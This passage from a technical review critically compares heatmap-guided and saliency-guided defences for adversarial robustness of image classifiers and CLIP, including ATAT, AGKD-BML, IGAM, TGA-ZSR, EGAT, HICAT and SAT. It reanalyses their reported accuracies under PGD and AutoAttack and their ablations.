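| ATAT | 91.89% | 63.81% | 76.22% | 28.72% |

On CIFAR-10, ATAT beats TLA by 12 points under attack and loses only about three points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. TLA is a fairly weak method to compare against, though. In the 2026 baselines given earlier, TRADES reached 57.15% under PGD-10 on a network of similar size.

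Li and colleagues report no AutoAttack result, and the CIFAR-100 figures suggest that PGD-20 is too short for this network. With plain adversarial training, accuracy is 29.24% under one-step FGSM, 24.82% under PGD-10 and 24.09% under PGD-20, so the last ten steps lower it by less than one point. ATAT's accuracy under the same attacks is 62.65%, 35.03% and 28.72%. Its drop of 6.3 points between PGD-10 and PGD-20 is larger than its remaining lead of 4.6 points over adversarial training.

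For their ablation, Li and colleagues show one CIFAR-10 image with the heatmaps of the undefended network and of networks trained with attention transfer, with logit pairing and with both. The heatmap of the full method overlaps the object best, but they report no accuracies for these versions. Logit pairing adds only 0.4 points to adversarial training in the table above, so the heatmap terms may well account for most of the gain. The student's pretrained weights and the clean images in its classification loss could also contribute, and no experiment separates these effects.

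Li and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking by plotting the loss around two test images. The loss surfaces were much smoother after training, but two images are too few to rule out gradient masking across the 10,000-image test set.

### The case against class-specific heatmaps

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *AGKD-BML*, argue that true-class Grad-CAM is a poor choice of target. In their example, an attack causes a picture of a German shepherd to be classified as a planetarium. The heatmap for "German shepherd" deteriorates somewhat, but the heatmap for "planetarium" changes far more, and its values become much larger than those for the correct class. Restoring the true-class heatmap would leave this false evidence in place. They say that matching the wrong-class heatmap doesn't help much either, because it only moves the false evidence onto the dog.

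Their student therefore copies the average of the teacher's last feature maps over all channels, which doesn't depend on a class. On CIFAR-10, they compared four kinds of target, apparently under PGD-20:

| Map that the student copies | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for the true class | 59.06% |
| Grad-CAM for the wrong class | 58.86% |
| Channel average | 65.93% |
| CAM averaged over all classes | 66.55% |

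Wang and colleagues chose the channel average because computing CAM for every class takes much longer. The comparison supports that choice when the student copies only one map, but it doesn't include a student that copies the true-class and wrong-class heatmaps together, as Proposition 1 requires.

Their explanation also only partly fits the results. Suppose two classes have clean CAM heatmaps (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and an attack changes them to (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). The scores go from 4 and 1 to 2 and 3, so the prediction flips, but the average of the two heatmaps is (1.5, 1, 0) both before and after. A heatmap averaged over classes can therefore miss the false evidence that Wang and colleagues want to remove, yet it gave the best result. Copying such maps may instead help by keeping the last layer's features stable in general.

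### What AGKD-BML gains under AutoAttack

The full method adds a second component, bidirectional metric learning (BML). It attacks an image towards the class that the network most easily confuses it with, and attacks an image of that class towards the first image's class. The loss then pulls the first attacked image's features towards those of its clean original and away from those of the second attacked image. Wang and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. Feature scattering also trains on a weak attack, but uses no heatmaps.

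| Training method | Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 1 | 90.0% | 70.5% | 36.64% |
| AGKD-BML | 2 | 91.99% | 71.02% | 37.07% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 7 | 86.19% | 45.57% | 44.04% |
| AGKD-BML | 7 | 86.25% | 57.30% | 50.59% |

AGKD-BML, trained with two attack steps, appears to have high clean accuracy and robustness, but AutoAttack lowers its robust accuracy by 34 points, to well below that of plain adversarial training. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of attacks in AutoAttack and suggest that the network is still useful against attacks known in advance. They had also argued that the network doesn't mask its gradients, because its accuracy fell steadily with more attack steps and larger budgets and was 88.67% under a gradient-free attack. The AutoAttack result shows that those checks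 guarantee little. ATAT trains with seven steps, but its high clean accuracy and PGD accuracy resemble those of the two-step network, so its robustness is also uncertain until someone tests it with AutoAttack.

The seven-step version is more credible. It beats adversarial training by 6.5 points under AutoAttack, with the same clean accuracy. However, Wang and colleagues stopped its training five epochs after lowering the learning rate, a schedule known to improve robustness, and compared it with an older baseline. In the 2026 baselines, plain adversarial training on the same architecture reached 87.49% clean accuracy and 50.96% under AutoAttack. Better-tuned adversarial training can therefore match AGKD-BML on both measures.

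In the ablation, BML alone reaches 60.51% under PGD-20, heatmap transfer alone 65.93%, and both together 71.02%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's, the figures are 56.53%, 60.71% and 63.67%. Adding heatmap transfer to BML therefore gains 10.5 points under PGD-20 and 7.1 under Carlini–Wagner. But these are components of the two-step method, whose robust accuracy fell by almost half under AutoAttack. The ablation includes neither AutoAttack results nor clean accuracies, so it can't show whether the gain from the heatmap term is real.

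### Copying the input gradients of a robust teacher

Two methods reverse the usual roles by training the teacher adversarially and the student only on clean images. The student learns to match the teacher's input gradients, which in robust networks tend to show recognisable objects. If robustness transferred this way, the student would avoid the computation needed to generate attacks and perhaps the loss of clean accuracy.

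In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) call their version input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM). The teacher is a network trained adversarially on one dataset, with its last layer refitted to another. A discriminator network learns to tell the student's input gradients from the teacher's, and the student is trained to fool it. A second term in the student's loss penalises the squared difference between the two gradients.

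*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two kinds of loss, but its teacher is normally trained adversarially on the student's own dataset. In the first phase, the student matches the teacher's gradient of the true-class score. In the second, it also matches its loss gradient to a pruned version of the teacher's map, which keeps only the highest-valued pixels. The share of pixels kept shrinks in steps to 50%. Sarkar and colleagues reason that an attacker should then be able to change the prediction only by changing the most important parts of the object, which leaves fewer useful perturbations.

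The two papers use the same Wide ResNet architecture and the same adversarially trained baseline on CIFAR-10:

| Student | Teacher's original dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: adversarial training | – | 87.3% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% |
| IGAM | MNIST | 93.6% | 56.9% | 43.5% | – |
| IGAM, images enlarged by a learned filter | Tiny-ImageNet | 93.2% | 44.5% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
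| IGAM, images enlarged by interpolation | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.7% | 47.6% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Sarkar and colleagues' method | CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 61.4% | 59.6% | 58.0% |

Chan and colleagues claim that IGAM gives higher clean accuracy than adversarial training and nearly the same robustness, which they attribute to the clean training images. The two IGAM students above 93% clean accuracy don't support the robustness claim, because their accuracy drops steeply as the attack gets longer. One of them had an MNIST teacher, a robust digit classifier that correctly classified only 33.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.12% under PGD-20, even after 100 epochs of refitting. This teacher had hardly any robustness on the task to transfer, so short attacks may just work badly on its student. The student trained with interpolated images supports the claim better, since it gained about 1.4 points in clean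 accuracy and lost about two points under PGD-100.

Chan and colleagues' tests of the loss weights show a direct trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-100 with a CIFAR-10 teacher, removing the discriminator term gives 78.4% clean accuracy and 3.9% accuracy under PGD-20, while raising its weight to 2 gives 62.4% and 21.7%. Training on clean images therefore doesn't prevent the loss of clean accuracy once the gradient matching is strong enough to improve robustness.

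Sarkar and colleagues claim a clean accuracy much closer to that of ordinary networks, and they do report AutoAttack results. Their student reaches 54.71% accuracy under the attack, compared with 53.08% for TRADES and 54.04% for adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. The student is only slightly more robust than the best alternatives in their table, but its clean accuracy is five to six points higher. If independent tests confirm these results, the method has the best combination of clean and robust accuracy among the CIFAR-10 methods in this section.

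Most of the gain comes from the second phase. After the first phase, in which the student copies the complete gradient map, the student has 88.7% clean accuracy and 47.0% under PGD-20, barely more than its teacher. Skipping the first phase and starting the second from the teacher's weights gives 84.5% and 51.1%. Keeping a fixed 50% of the pixels in the second phase, without the gradual reduction, still gives 89.5% and 57.9%. The choice of teacher also matters. A teacher trained adversarially on Tiny-ImageNet and refitted to clean CIFAR-10 images produces a student with 87.6% clean accuracy and only 46.6% under PGD-20.

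The signs in the second-phase formulas seem inconsistent. The gradient of the loss normally points towards changes that make the true class less likely, while the teacher's map points towards changes that raise its score. Training the gradient to match the map without changing the sign of either would give gradient-based attacks a misleading direction. The code may handle the signs differently, and AutoAttack's gradient-free component offers some protection against this problem, but the discrepancy is still a reason to replicate the experiment.

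Both methods also take less time than adversarial training. Chan and colleagues report 347 seconds per epoch, compared with 815 for adversarial training, and Sarkar and colleagues report 6 hours, compared with 30. The 6 hours cover only the student's two phases, so the 30 hours of adversarial training must be added unless a robust teacher already exists.

### Text-guided heatmaps for CLIP

Researchers have also applied this design to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and classifies an image by finding the class description whose vector is most similar to the image's. It can do this for classes it wasn't specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images from one dataset makes it more robust on other datasets, but lowers its clean accuracy and weakens its zero-shot ability.

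Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, use the original CLIP as the teacher. Their method, TGA-ZSR, computes a heatmap from a text prompt that names the true class. If $f_i(x)$ is the feature vector of image patch $i$ and $g(t)$ is the vector of the prompt, the heatmap's value at that patch is

$$A_i(x)=f_i(x)\cdot g(t).$$

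The text vector replaces the classifier weights used in CAM, so computing the heatmap requires no gradients. The method then enlarges and normalises the heatmap, so its sum is no longer tied to the class score.

Write $A^{\text{orig}}$ for the original model's heatmap and $A$ for that of the model in training. The loss has the same structure as ATAT's, without logit pairing:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\,\|A(x')-A^{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2+\beta\,\|A(x)-A^{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2.$$

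Yu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet and tested it on that dataset and 15 others, with a budget of 1/255. Two of their comparison methods also stay close to the original model but use no heatmaps: FARE matches its image features, and PMG-AFT matches its class probabilities. The averages over the 16 datasets are as follows:

| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
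| None | 64.42% | 4.90% | 0.09% |
| Adversarial, no guidance | 43.36% | 28.83% | 28.28% |
| FARE | 59.85% | 18.25% | 19.78% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.60% | 32.51% | 30.78% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.44% | 42.09% | 30.86% |

TGA-ZSR leads PMG-AFT by 9.6 points under PGD but by less than 0.1 under AutoAttack, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the AutoAttack improvement is limited. They also lowered β from 0.05 to 0.009 for the AutoAttack test, so the method's clean and AutoAttack accuracies in the table come from different networks.

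The PGD test was probably too weak. On STL-10, one of the 16 datasets, the undefended model kept 26% accuracy under PGD but only 0.03% under AutoAttack. PGD's step size was 1/255, the same as the perturbation budget, so the attack could hardly refine a perturbation. TGA-ZSR's results are also unusually sensitive to the loss weights. Raising α from 0.08 to 0.09 lowers average accuracy under PGD from 41.96% to 32.31%, and lowering β from 0.05 to 0.03 lowers it to 31.58%. Because such small changes have such large effects, the measured robustness may partly reflect how well the attack works on each network.

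In the ablation, adversarial fine-tuning alone gives 44.97% clean accuracy and 29.45% accuracy under PGD. Matching heatmaps on attacked images raises these to 49.96% and 31.71%. Matching them on clean images as well raises them to 56.48% and 41.96%, so most of the apparent gain in robustness comes from the clean-image matching.

Yu and colleagues also replaced the text-guided heatmaps with Grad-CAM. This version reached 45.02% clean accuracy and 29.47% under PGD, which they consider comparable to PMG-AFT. Adversarial fine-tuning without a heatmap term achieved almost exactly the same results. Grad-CAM matching therefore contributed nothing measurable in this test, although loss weights chosen for the text-guided version may not suit it.

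### Later comparisons on CLIP

Recent work on CLIP still uses heatmaps, if only to illustrate results. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) shows example images for which the fine-tuned model's attention maps under attack resemble the clean ones. Such examples can't establish whether the stable maps caused the correct predictions or merely accompanied them.

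Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) provide more informative figures in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned CLIP on the much larger ImageNet and compared several methods at four budgets. One of these, TeCoA, uses adversarial fine-tuning with a loss that compares images with class descriptions. It uses no guidance from the original model, so the difference between TGA-ZSR and TeCoA is a reasonable estimate of what the heatmap terms add. The figures below are averages over 16 datasets, with the same budget in training and testing.

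| Budget | TeCoA, clean | TGA-ZSR, clean | TeCoA, robust | TGA-ZSR, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.31% | 58.37% | 38.43% | 37.66% |
| 2/255 | 49.20% | 52.57% | 26.33% | 29.32% |
| 3/255 | 42.87% | 47.72% | 18.87% | 23.16% |
| 4/255 | 37.45% | 43.86% | 13.95% | 18.71% |

Clean accuracy is two to six points higher with the heatmap terms, and the advantage grows with the budget. Robust accuracy is slightly lower at 1/255, the budget of the original experiments, and three to five points higher at the other budgets. These results are better evidence than the original comparison that a teacher's heatmaps can preserve clean accuracy, because the choice of attack heavily influenced the original results.

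Methods that don't use heatmaps can also bring this benefit, however. At 2/255, FARE has the same robust accuracy as TGA-ZSR (29.34%) and 4.5 points higher clean accuracy (57.09%). PMG-AFT beats TGA-ZSR on both measures at 1/255 and 2/255, and falls slightly behind on both at the two larger budgets. Cui and colleagues' own method, which doesn't use a heatmap either, reaches 59.60% clean and 35.09% robust accuracy at 2/255, the highest averages in their comparison. It penalises changes in the image's feature vector, most heavily in the directions that matter for matching images to texts.

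## Experiments that take the target from masks and annotations

If a teacher network recognises boats partly by the water around them, a student trained to match its heatmaps learns to use the water too. A mask drawn by a person marks only the boat, so a loss that pulls the heatmap towards the mask can correct a wrong heatmap.

Drawing masks is laborious, so researchers also use bounding boxes, the output of segmentation software, or something they can compute directly from the image. These substitutes are less certain to mark the object, so it matters whether an increase in robustness depends on what the mask shows or would appear with almost any mask.

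### The four losses of EGAT

The most complete experiment is EGAT, the method by Chen and colleagues, whose generalisation bound did not explain its robustness. With the weights they used, the total loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{EGAT}}=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}+\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second compares the clean image $x$ with its attacked version $x'$:

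$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)+0.2\,\|H(x)-H(x')\|_2,$$

where $f_\theta$ gives the class probabilities and $H$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap. The KL part has the same form as the second term of TRADES, with a weight of only 0.5. The heatmap part is a consistency term like those in the earlier defences, and its weight in the total loss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The third term is the binary cross-entropy between the clean heatmap and a mask $M(x)$, a greyscale copy of the image. Chen and colleagues chose this mask because it takes no extra work to produce and shows object boundaries and patterns of light that often correspond to meaningful content.

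The fourth term uses mixup, which blends two training images. EGAT blends images $x_i$ and $x_j$ of the same class in random proportions $b$ and $1-b$ to make a new image $\tilde x$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\|b\,H(x_i)+(1-b)\,H(x_j)-H(\tilde x)\|_1+\|H(x)\|_1.$$

The network has to classify the blend correctly, and the blend's heatmap has to match the same blend of the two heatmaps. The last term favours small heatmap values, so it works against the mask term, which rewards high values wherever the picture is bright.

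A greyscale copy records brightness, which may have little to do with the object. Suppose a dark dog has a brightness of 0.2 and the floor behind it 0.9, and treat each as one cell. A heatmap of 0.9 on the dog and 0.1 on the floor has an average cross-entropy of 1.97 against this mask, while a heatmap of 0.1 on the dog and 0.9 on the floor has 0.43. Minimizing the mask term therefore pushes the heatmap strongly toward the floor. With a white dog on a dark floor, it would push the heatmap toward the dog.

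### Results on eight sets of photographs

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on two benchmarks, VLCS and Terra Incognita. VLCS combines four older datasets and has about 25,000 photographs in five classes. Terra Incognita has about 11,000 wildlife photographs in ten classes, taken by automatic cameras at four locations. Each VLCS dataset and each Terra Incognita location is a separate domain with its own training and test images. The attack was PGD-10 with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

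They compared EGAT with ordinary training and six other methods, including IGR (the input-gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez) and DRE (which keeps heatmaps consistent across different parts of the training data). The "best other" column gives the highest accuracy under attack among the six in each domain.

| Domain | Clean, ordinary | Clean, EGAT | PGD, ordinary | PGD, best other | PGD, EGAT |
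|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 98.68% | 99.66% | 38.51% | 77.43% | 98.23% |
| LabelMe | 76.17% | 78.74% | 4.24% | 7.31% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 81.25% | 83.61% | 7.04% | 12.38% | 52.19% |
| VOC2007 | 84.88% | 86.66% | 12.96% | 15.55% | 45.18% |
| Location 38 | 86.02% | 85.22% | 9.82% | 41.93% | 54.52% |
| Location 43 | 80.35% | 81.73% | 16.37% | 18.42% | 48.34% |
| Location 46 | 79.06% | 78.74% | 3.61% | 3.83% | 42.40% |
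| Location 100 | 92.34% | 91.24% | 12.13% | 24.01% | 55.27% |

EGAT had by far the highest robust accuracy in every domain, and its clean accuracy was within about one point of ordinary training's or higher. It also did best or nearly best under FGSM, FGSM with momentum, and an attack that uses an image generator to make changes that fit the picture's content. Its accuracy still fell steeply as the attack budget grew. At the larger PGD budgets on Terra Incognita, its accuracy was about 10–20%, while most of the other methods were near zero.

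The comparison leaves out the obvious competitors, PGD adversarial training and TRADES, which makes EGAT's lead less impressive. One of the six methods, DMADA, counts as adversarial training, but under attack it is less accurate than ordinary training in six of the eight domains. The table therefore shows that EGAT beats methods with little resistance to PGD. The ordinary network's accuracy under attack on Caltech101, 38.51%, is also high for an undefended network, which suggests that the attack was weak there.

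### Removing the mask term

The ablation by Chen and colleagues is more informative than their main comparison. They retrained EGAT without the mask term and, separately, without the whole adversarial loss. The version without the mask term still trains on attacked images with a KL penalty, so it is the closest the experiment has to a TRADES baseline.

On Caltech101, where accuracy is close to its ceiling, EGAT had 97.34% robust accuracy without the mask term and 98.23% with it. In the other seven domains, the results were as follows:

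| Domain | Clean, no mask | Clean, full EGAT | PGD, no mask | PGD, full EGAT | PGD, no adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 74.05% | 78.74% | 55.66% | 55.66% | 11.32% |
| SUN09 | 82.15% | 83.61% | 55.23% | 52.19% | 7.42% |
| VOC2007 | 86.29% | 86.66% | 47.59% | 45.18% | 17.22% |
| Location 38 | 82.53% | 85.22% | 54.33% | 54.52% | 36.22% |
| Location 43 | 81.10% | 81.73% | 49.60% | 48.34% | 18.89% |
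| Location 46 | 79.48% | 78.74% | 42.82% | 42.40% | 4.35% |
| Location 100 | 91.16% | 91.24% | 62.40% | 55.27% | 26.64% |

The mask term doesn't make EGAT more robust. Removing it raises robust accuracy in five of the eight domains, lowers it in two and makes no difference in one, and the average rises by about 1.6 points. EGAT without the mask term also beats all six competing methods in every domain, so its lead over them doesn't depend on that term.

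Most of the individual differences are small. If the four locations in Terra Incognita have similar numbers of test images, each has about 550, and the standard error of a difference between two networks is about three points. The 7-point drop at Location 100 is then probably real, but the others could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They acknowledge that the mask term can slightly reduce robustness, and suggest that leaving it out may be reasonable when nobody needs the explanations.

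Clean accuracy, by contrast, is higher with the mask in six of the seven domains in the table, and by an average of 1.3 points over all seven. The largest gain, 4.7 points on LabelMe, is well outside sampling error if the VLCS domains are also of similar size. The mask may therefore move the network along the usual trade-off, towards more clean accuracy and less robustness. A smaller weight on the adversarial loss might do the same without any heatmap, but the experiment doesn't test this.

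The adversarial loss provides most of the robustness. Without it, accuracy under PGD falls by about 28 to 45 points in six of the seven domains. Comparing the network trained without this loss to the ordinary network doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because the ordinary network also lacks the mixup term.

Chen and colleagues removed the whole adversarial loss, including the Grad-CAM consistency term. They didn't train a version with the KL penalty but without the consistency term, so the ablation tests only one of EGAT's uses of heatmaps. Because the consistency term has a small weight, the KL penalty could account for all the robustness, but the results don't show whether it does.

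Chen and colleagues argue that the mask is still worthwhile because it improves explanations, which they measure by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the true class's probability when they delete the region that the heatmap highlights, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when they keep only that region, so lower is better. They cite Location 46 as evidence, where the mask term raises comprehensiveness from 37.73 to 58.44, but it also worsens sufficiency from 33.12 to 52.12. Comprehensiveness improves in four of the eight domains and sufficiency in only two, so the grey mask doesn't reliably improve explanations either.

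### Better and worse masks

A poor mask might explain the weak effect on robustness. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the grey copy or replacing it with masks drawn by people. They then measured clean accuracy on domains the network hadn't trained on. They name VOC2007 as the training domain, but their figures for standard EGAT are identical to those they report elsewhere for training on Caltech101, so they probably trained on Caltech101.

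| Mask | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey copy | 38.15% | 39.04% | 46.59% |
| Grey copy with light noise | 38.02% | 38.58% | 46.55% |
| Grey copy with heavy noise | 36.86% | 37.42% | 40.96% |
| Drawn by people | 40.19% | 45.44% | 56.80% |

Human masks raise accuracy on unfamiliar photographs by two to ten points, so the mask's content matters for such photographs. Heavy noise has a smaller effect. With a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it hides most of the image, but accuracy on LabelMe and SUN09 falls by less than two points. Either the network learns little from the grey copy in those cases or it averages out the noise over many images. A version with no mask would help distinguish these explanations, but the test doesn't include one.

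Changing the explanation method had effects of similar size. With SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image, accuracy on SUN09 rose to 44.50%, almost as high as with human masks. Chen and colleagues give no robust accuracy for any of these variants, so their experiment provides no evidence on whether human masks improve robustness where the grey copy did not.

In a broader test of unfamiliar domains, Chen and colleagues trained on each VLCS dataset and tested on the other three. EGAT had the best average rank among six methods. However, for three pairs of datasets, its two closest rivals, DRE and SGDrop, each have the same accuracy to two decimals when the training and test datasets are swapped. For example, DRE has 34.75% both when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09 and when trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101. This is almost certainly a copying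 error, so the ranking is unreliable.

Hong, Chen and colleagues, from the same group, had already argued in *From Attribution to Action* (2025) that poor masks can do harm. They used the same cross-entropy between Grad-CAM heatmaps and masks, on the same two benchmarks but without adversarial training. They trained a second network, the masker, to find regions that give the classifier high confidence on their own and leave it with low confidence when removed. For comparison, they took masks from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model that can outline the surroundings instead of the object.

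Hong and colleagues blurred everything outside each kind of mask and tested five classifiers on the resulting images. All five were more accurate with the masker's regions than with SAM's. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because the masker was trained to select whatever keeps a classifier confident. If water helps to identify boats, the mask may include the water. The mask would then have the same fault as a teacher's heatmap, although it may still improve accuracy on familiar images.

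Training with accurate segmentation masks can make heatmaps match objects better. In *CAMAL*, Hundal (2026) reports significantly better alignment in all settings, while performance on new data improved or stayed comparable, so better alignment doesn't always bring better predictions.

### Masks that subtract the background's evidence

Masks can also influence adversarial training without serving as the heatmap's target. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, 2026) start from methods that perturb an image to make the network more confident in the true class, and then train the network to give similar outputs on attacked images. They found that this confidence often comes from the background. As the perturbation grew, the Grad-CAM heatmap overlapped more with the background.

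Their method, HICAT, uses a mask to cut out the background and computes the network's class scores for the background alone. It subtracts a share of these scores from the scores for the whole image, and the result becomes the target for the attacked image. With $z$ for the scores of the whole image and $z_B$ for those of the background, the target is

$$z^*=z-w\,z_B,\qquad 0\le w\le1.$$

The share $w$ varies between images because the background sometimes helps identify the object. When Luo and colleagues removed the background from ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell substantially for many classes but stayed about the same or improved for others. A snowplough, for instance, is easier to recognise in snow. Their earlier method always subtracted the full background scores, and HICAT improved on it by about two points in clean accuracy and 1.5 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

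It is less clear that HICAT identifies useful backgrounds. A small network predicts $w$ from a precomputed label, which is close to +1 if hiding the object lowers the confidence in the true class and close to −1 if hiding it raises the confidence. A label of +1 means nothing should be subtracted. But a dog in front of a blank wall gets +1, although the wall doesn't help identify the dog. A boat on water also gets +1, even if the water supplies half the network's confidence.

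Unlike Chen and colleagues, Luo and colleagues tested how mask quality affects robust accuracy. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with masks from five sources, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. SOLO, like SAM, is a segmentation model.

| Source of the mask | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 85.92% | 54.56% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 86.10% | 54.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 86.38% | 55.08% |
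| SOLO | 86.81% | 55.62% |
| SAM | 87.42% | 56.10% |

Replacing Grad-CAM masks with SAM masks improves both measures by about 1.5 points. This gain is larger than the variation between training runs in similar experiments, but the differences between neighbouring rows are not. Better masks can therefore improve robustness when they are used to choose which evidence to subtract. An inaccurate mask directly harms this method by causing it to subtract evidence that belongs to the object. A heatmap target doesn't affect the scores in this way, so the result may not carry over to EGAT.

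### Annotations that set the direction of the perturbation

Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, use bounding boxes and segmentation masks to replace the attack itself. If a network is linear near an image, the smallest perturbation that raises the score $s_j$ of a wrong class above the score $s_y$ of the true class points in the direction

$$\nabla s_j(x)-\nabla s_y(x).$$

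Finding the best wrong class takes extra computation, so they keep only the second part, $-\nabla s_y(x)$, the negative of the true class's input gradient. They replace the gradient $\nabla s_y(x)$ with the annotation, using +1 for every pixel inside the box or mask and −1 for every pixel outside. At a budget of 8/255, the resulting perturbation darkens the whole object by 8 levels and brightens the whole background by 8 levels. Early in training, most pixels get a random sign instead, and the share of random signs shrinks over time.

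The last substitution loses most of what makes a perturbation adversarial, because a real gradient changes sign many times within an object and the box can't reproduce that. For example, if three pixels inside the box have a true-class gradient of (2, −3, 0.5), an attack with budget ε would change them by (−ε, +ε, −ε), which lowers the score by 5.5ε. The box gives (−ε, −ε, −ε), which raises the score by 0.5ε.

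Mangla and colleagues tested their saliency-based adversarial training (SAT) alone and combined with PGD training or TRADES. The combined versions choose at random, for each perturbation, whether to generate it with SAT or with the other method. They also trained controls with random noise of the same maximum size. They used bounding boxes from Tiny ImageNet and segmentation masks from Flower-17. The table gives accuracy under five-step PGD at a budget of 3/255.

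| Training method | Tiny ImageNet | Flower-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Ordinary with noise | 0.77% | 36.2% |
| SAT | 0.77% | 38.93% |
| PGD | 11.37% | 70.3% |
| PGD with noise | 11.66% | 72.71% |
| PGD and SAT | 12.91% | 75.00% |
| TRADES | 11.09% | 73.67% |
| TRADES with noise | 12.58% | 74.0% |
| TRADES and SAT | 12.96% | 77.20% |

Noise alone produces a good part of the improvement. Compared with the noise controls, the annotations add two to three points on Flower-17 and between zero and 1.3 on Tiny ImageNet. Flower-17 has only 1,360 images, so its test set is small. An undefended accuracy of 34% also suggests that five attack steps are too few. The robustness comparisons don't report clean accuracy, so any loss there is unknown.

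CIFAR-10 has no annotations, so Mangla and colleagues drew boxes around the regions that a teacher's Grad-CAM++ heatmap highlighted. At a budget of 2/255, the four versions with boxes reached between 19.94% and 22.94%, and random noise reached 22.85%, so the location of the boxes made no measurable difference when SAT was the only defence. Detailed gradient maps from an adversarially trained teacher reached up to 26.79%, perhaps because they keep some of the sign changes that boxes lose.

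The combined methods take only about 50–70% as long to train as PGD or TRADES alone, because annotations replace many of the attack computations. This saving is useful in practice even if the annotations add little robustness.

### Irrelevant and random cues

None of these experiments trains a network on deliberately wrong masks. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) did train networks that answer questions about images on such masks. They retested HINT, whose loss uses data on where people looked, and the related method self-critical reasoning (SCR), again on a test set whose usual answers differ from those in training.

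Shrestha and colleagues also tested both methods with three other kinds of cue. One reversed the human importance scores, so the network learned to be most sensitive to the regions people had ignored. Another assigned random scores to the regions, and the last drew new random scores in every epoch. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Cues used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline network) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
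| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant (human scores reversed) | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new in every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Wrong and random cues worked as well as human ones. The small differences were not statistically significant, and networks trained with human cues and with other cues were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods help by making the network fit its training data less closely. HINT with human cues lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%, which weakened the network's tendency to give the usual answer. To test this explanation, they replaced the cues with a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. With the penalty applied to just 1% of the training questions, the network reached 48.9% accuracy.

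HINT trained with human cues did base more of its correct answers on relevant regions than the other versions, but still only about 30% of them. On a second dataset, where the usual answers were the same in training and testing, HINT's accuracy was 61.3% with human cues, 60.3% with irrelevant cues and about 59.5% with random ones, all below the baseline of 64.4%.

This result doesn't transfer directly to adversarial robustness, because anything that makes a network forget the usual answers raises accuracy on the first test set, and attacks on image classifiers don't work that way. But the result shows that a heatmap loss can raise accuracy by eight points even when its target is wrong, so an improvement over a network without the loss isn't evidence that the target's content helped. A simple equivalent control for EGAT would be to train with the photographic negative of the grey copy. If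 clean accuracy on LabelMe still rose by nearly five points, the gain would come from the additional heatmap penalty and not from what the mask shows.

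## Do heatmaps and robustness move together?

Arguments for a heatmap loss term often start from the observation that networks that resist attacks tend to have cleaner and steadier heatmaps than networks that don't. But adversarial training could produce both the robust predictions and the clean maps, in which case a loss that improved only the maps would not make the network more robust. Testing whether better heatmaps improve robustness requires changing the maps and measuring robust accuracy.

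Observations of trained networks support a link between heatmaps and robustness, but a weaker one than researchers often assume. In most experiments that change the heatmaps directly, robust accuracy stays about the same.

### Cleaner maps after adversarial training

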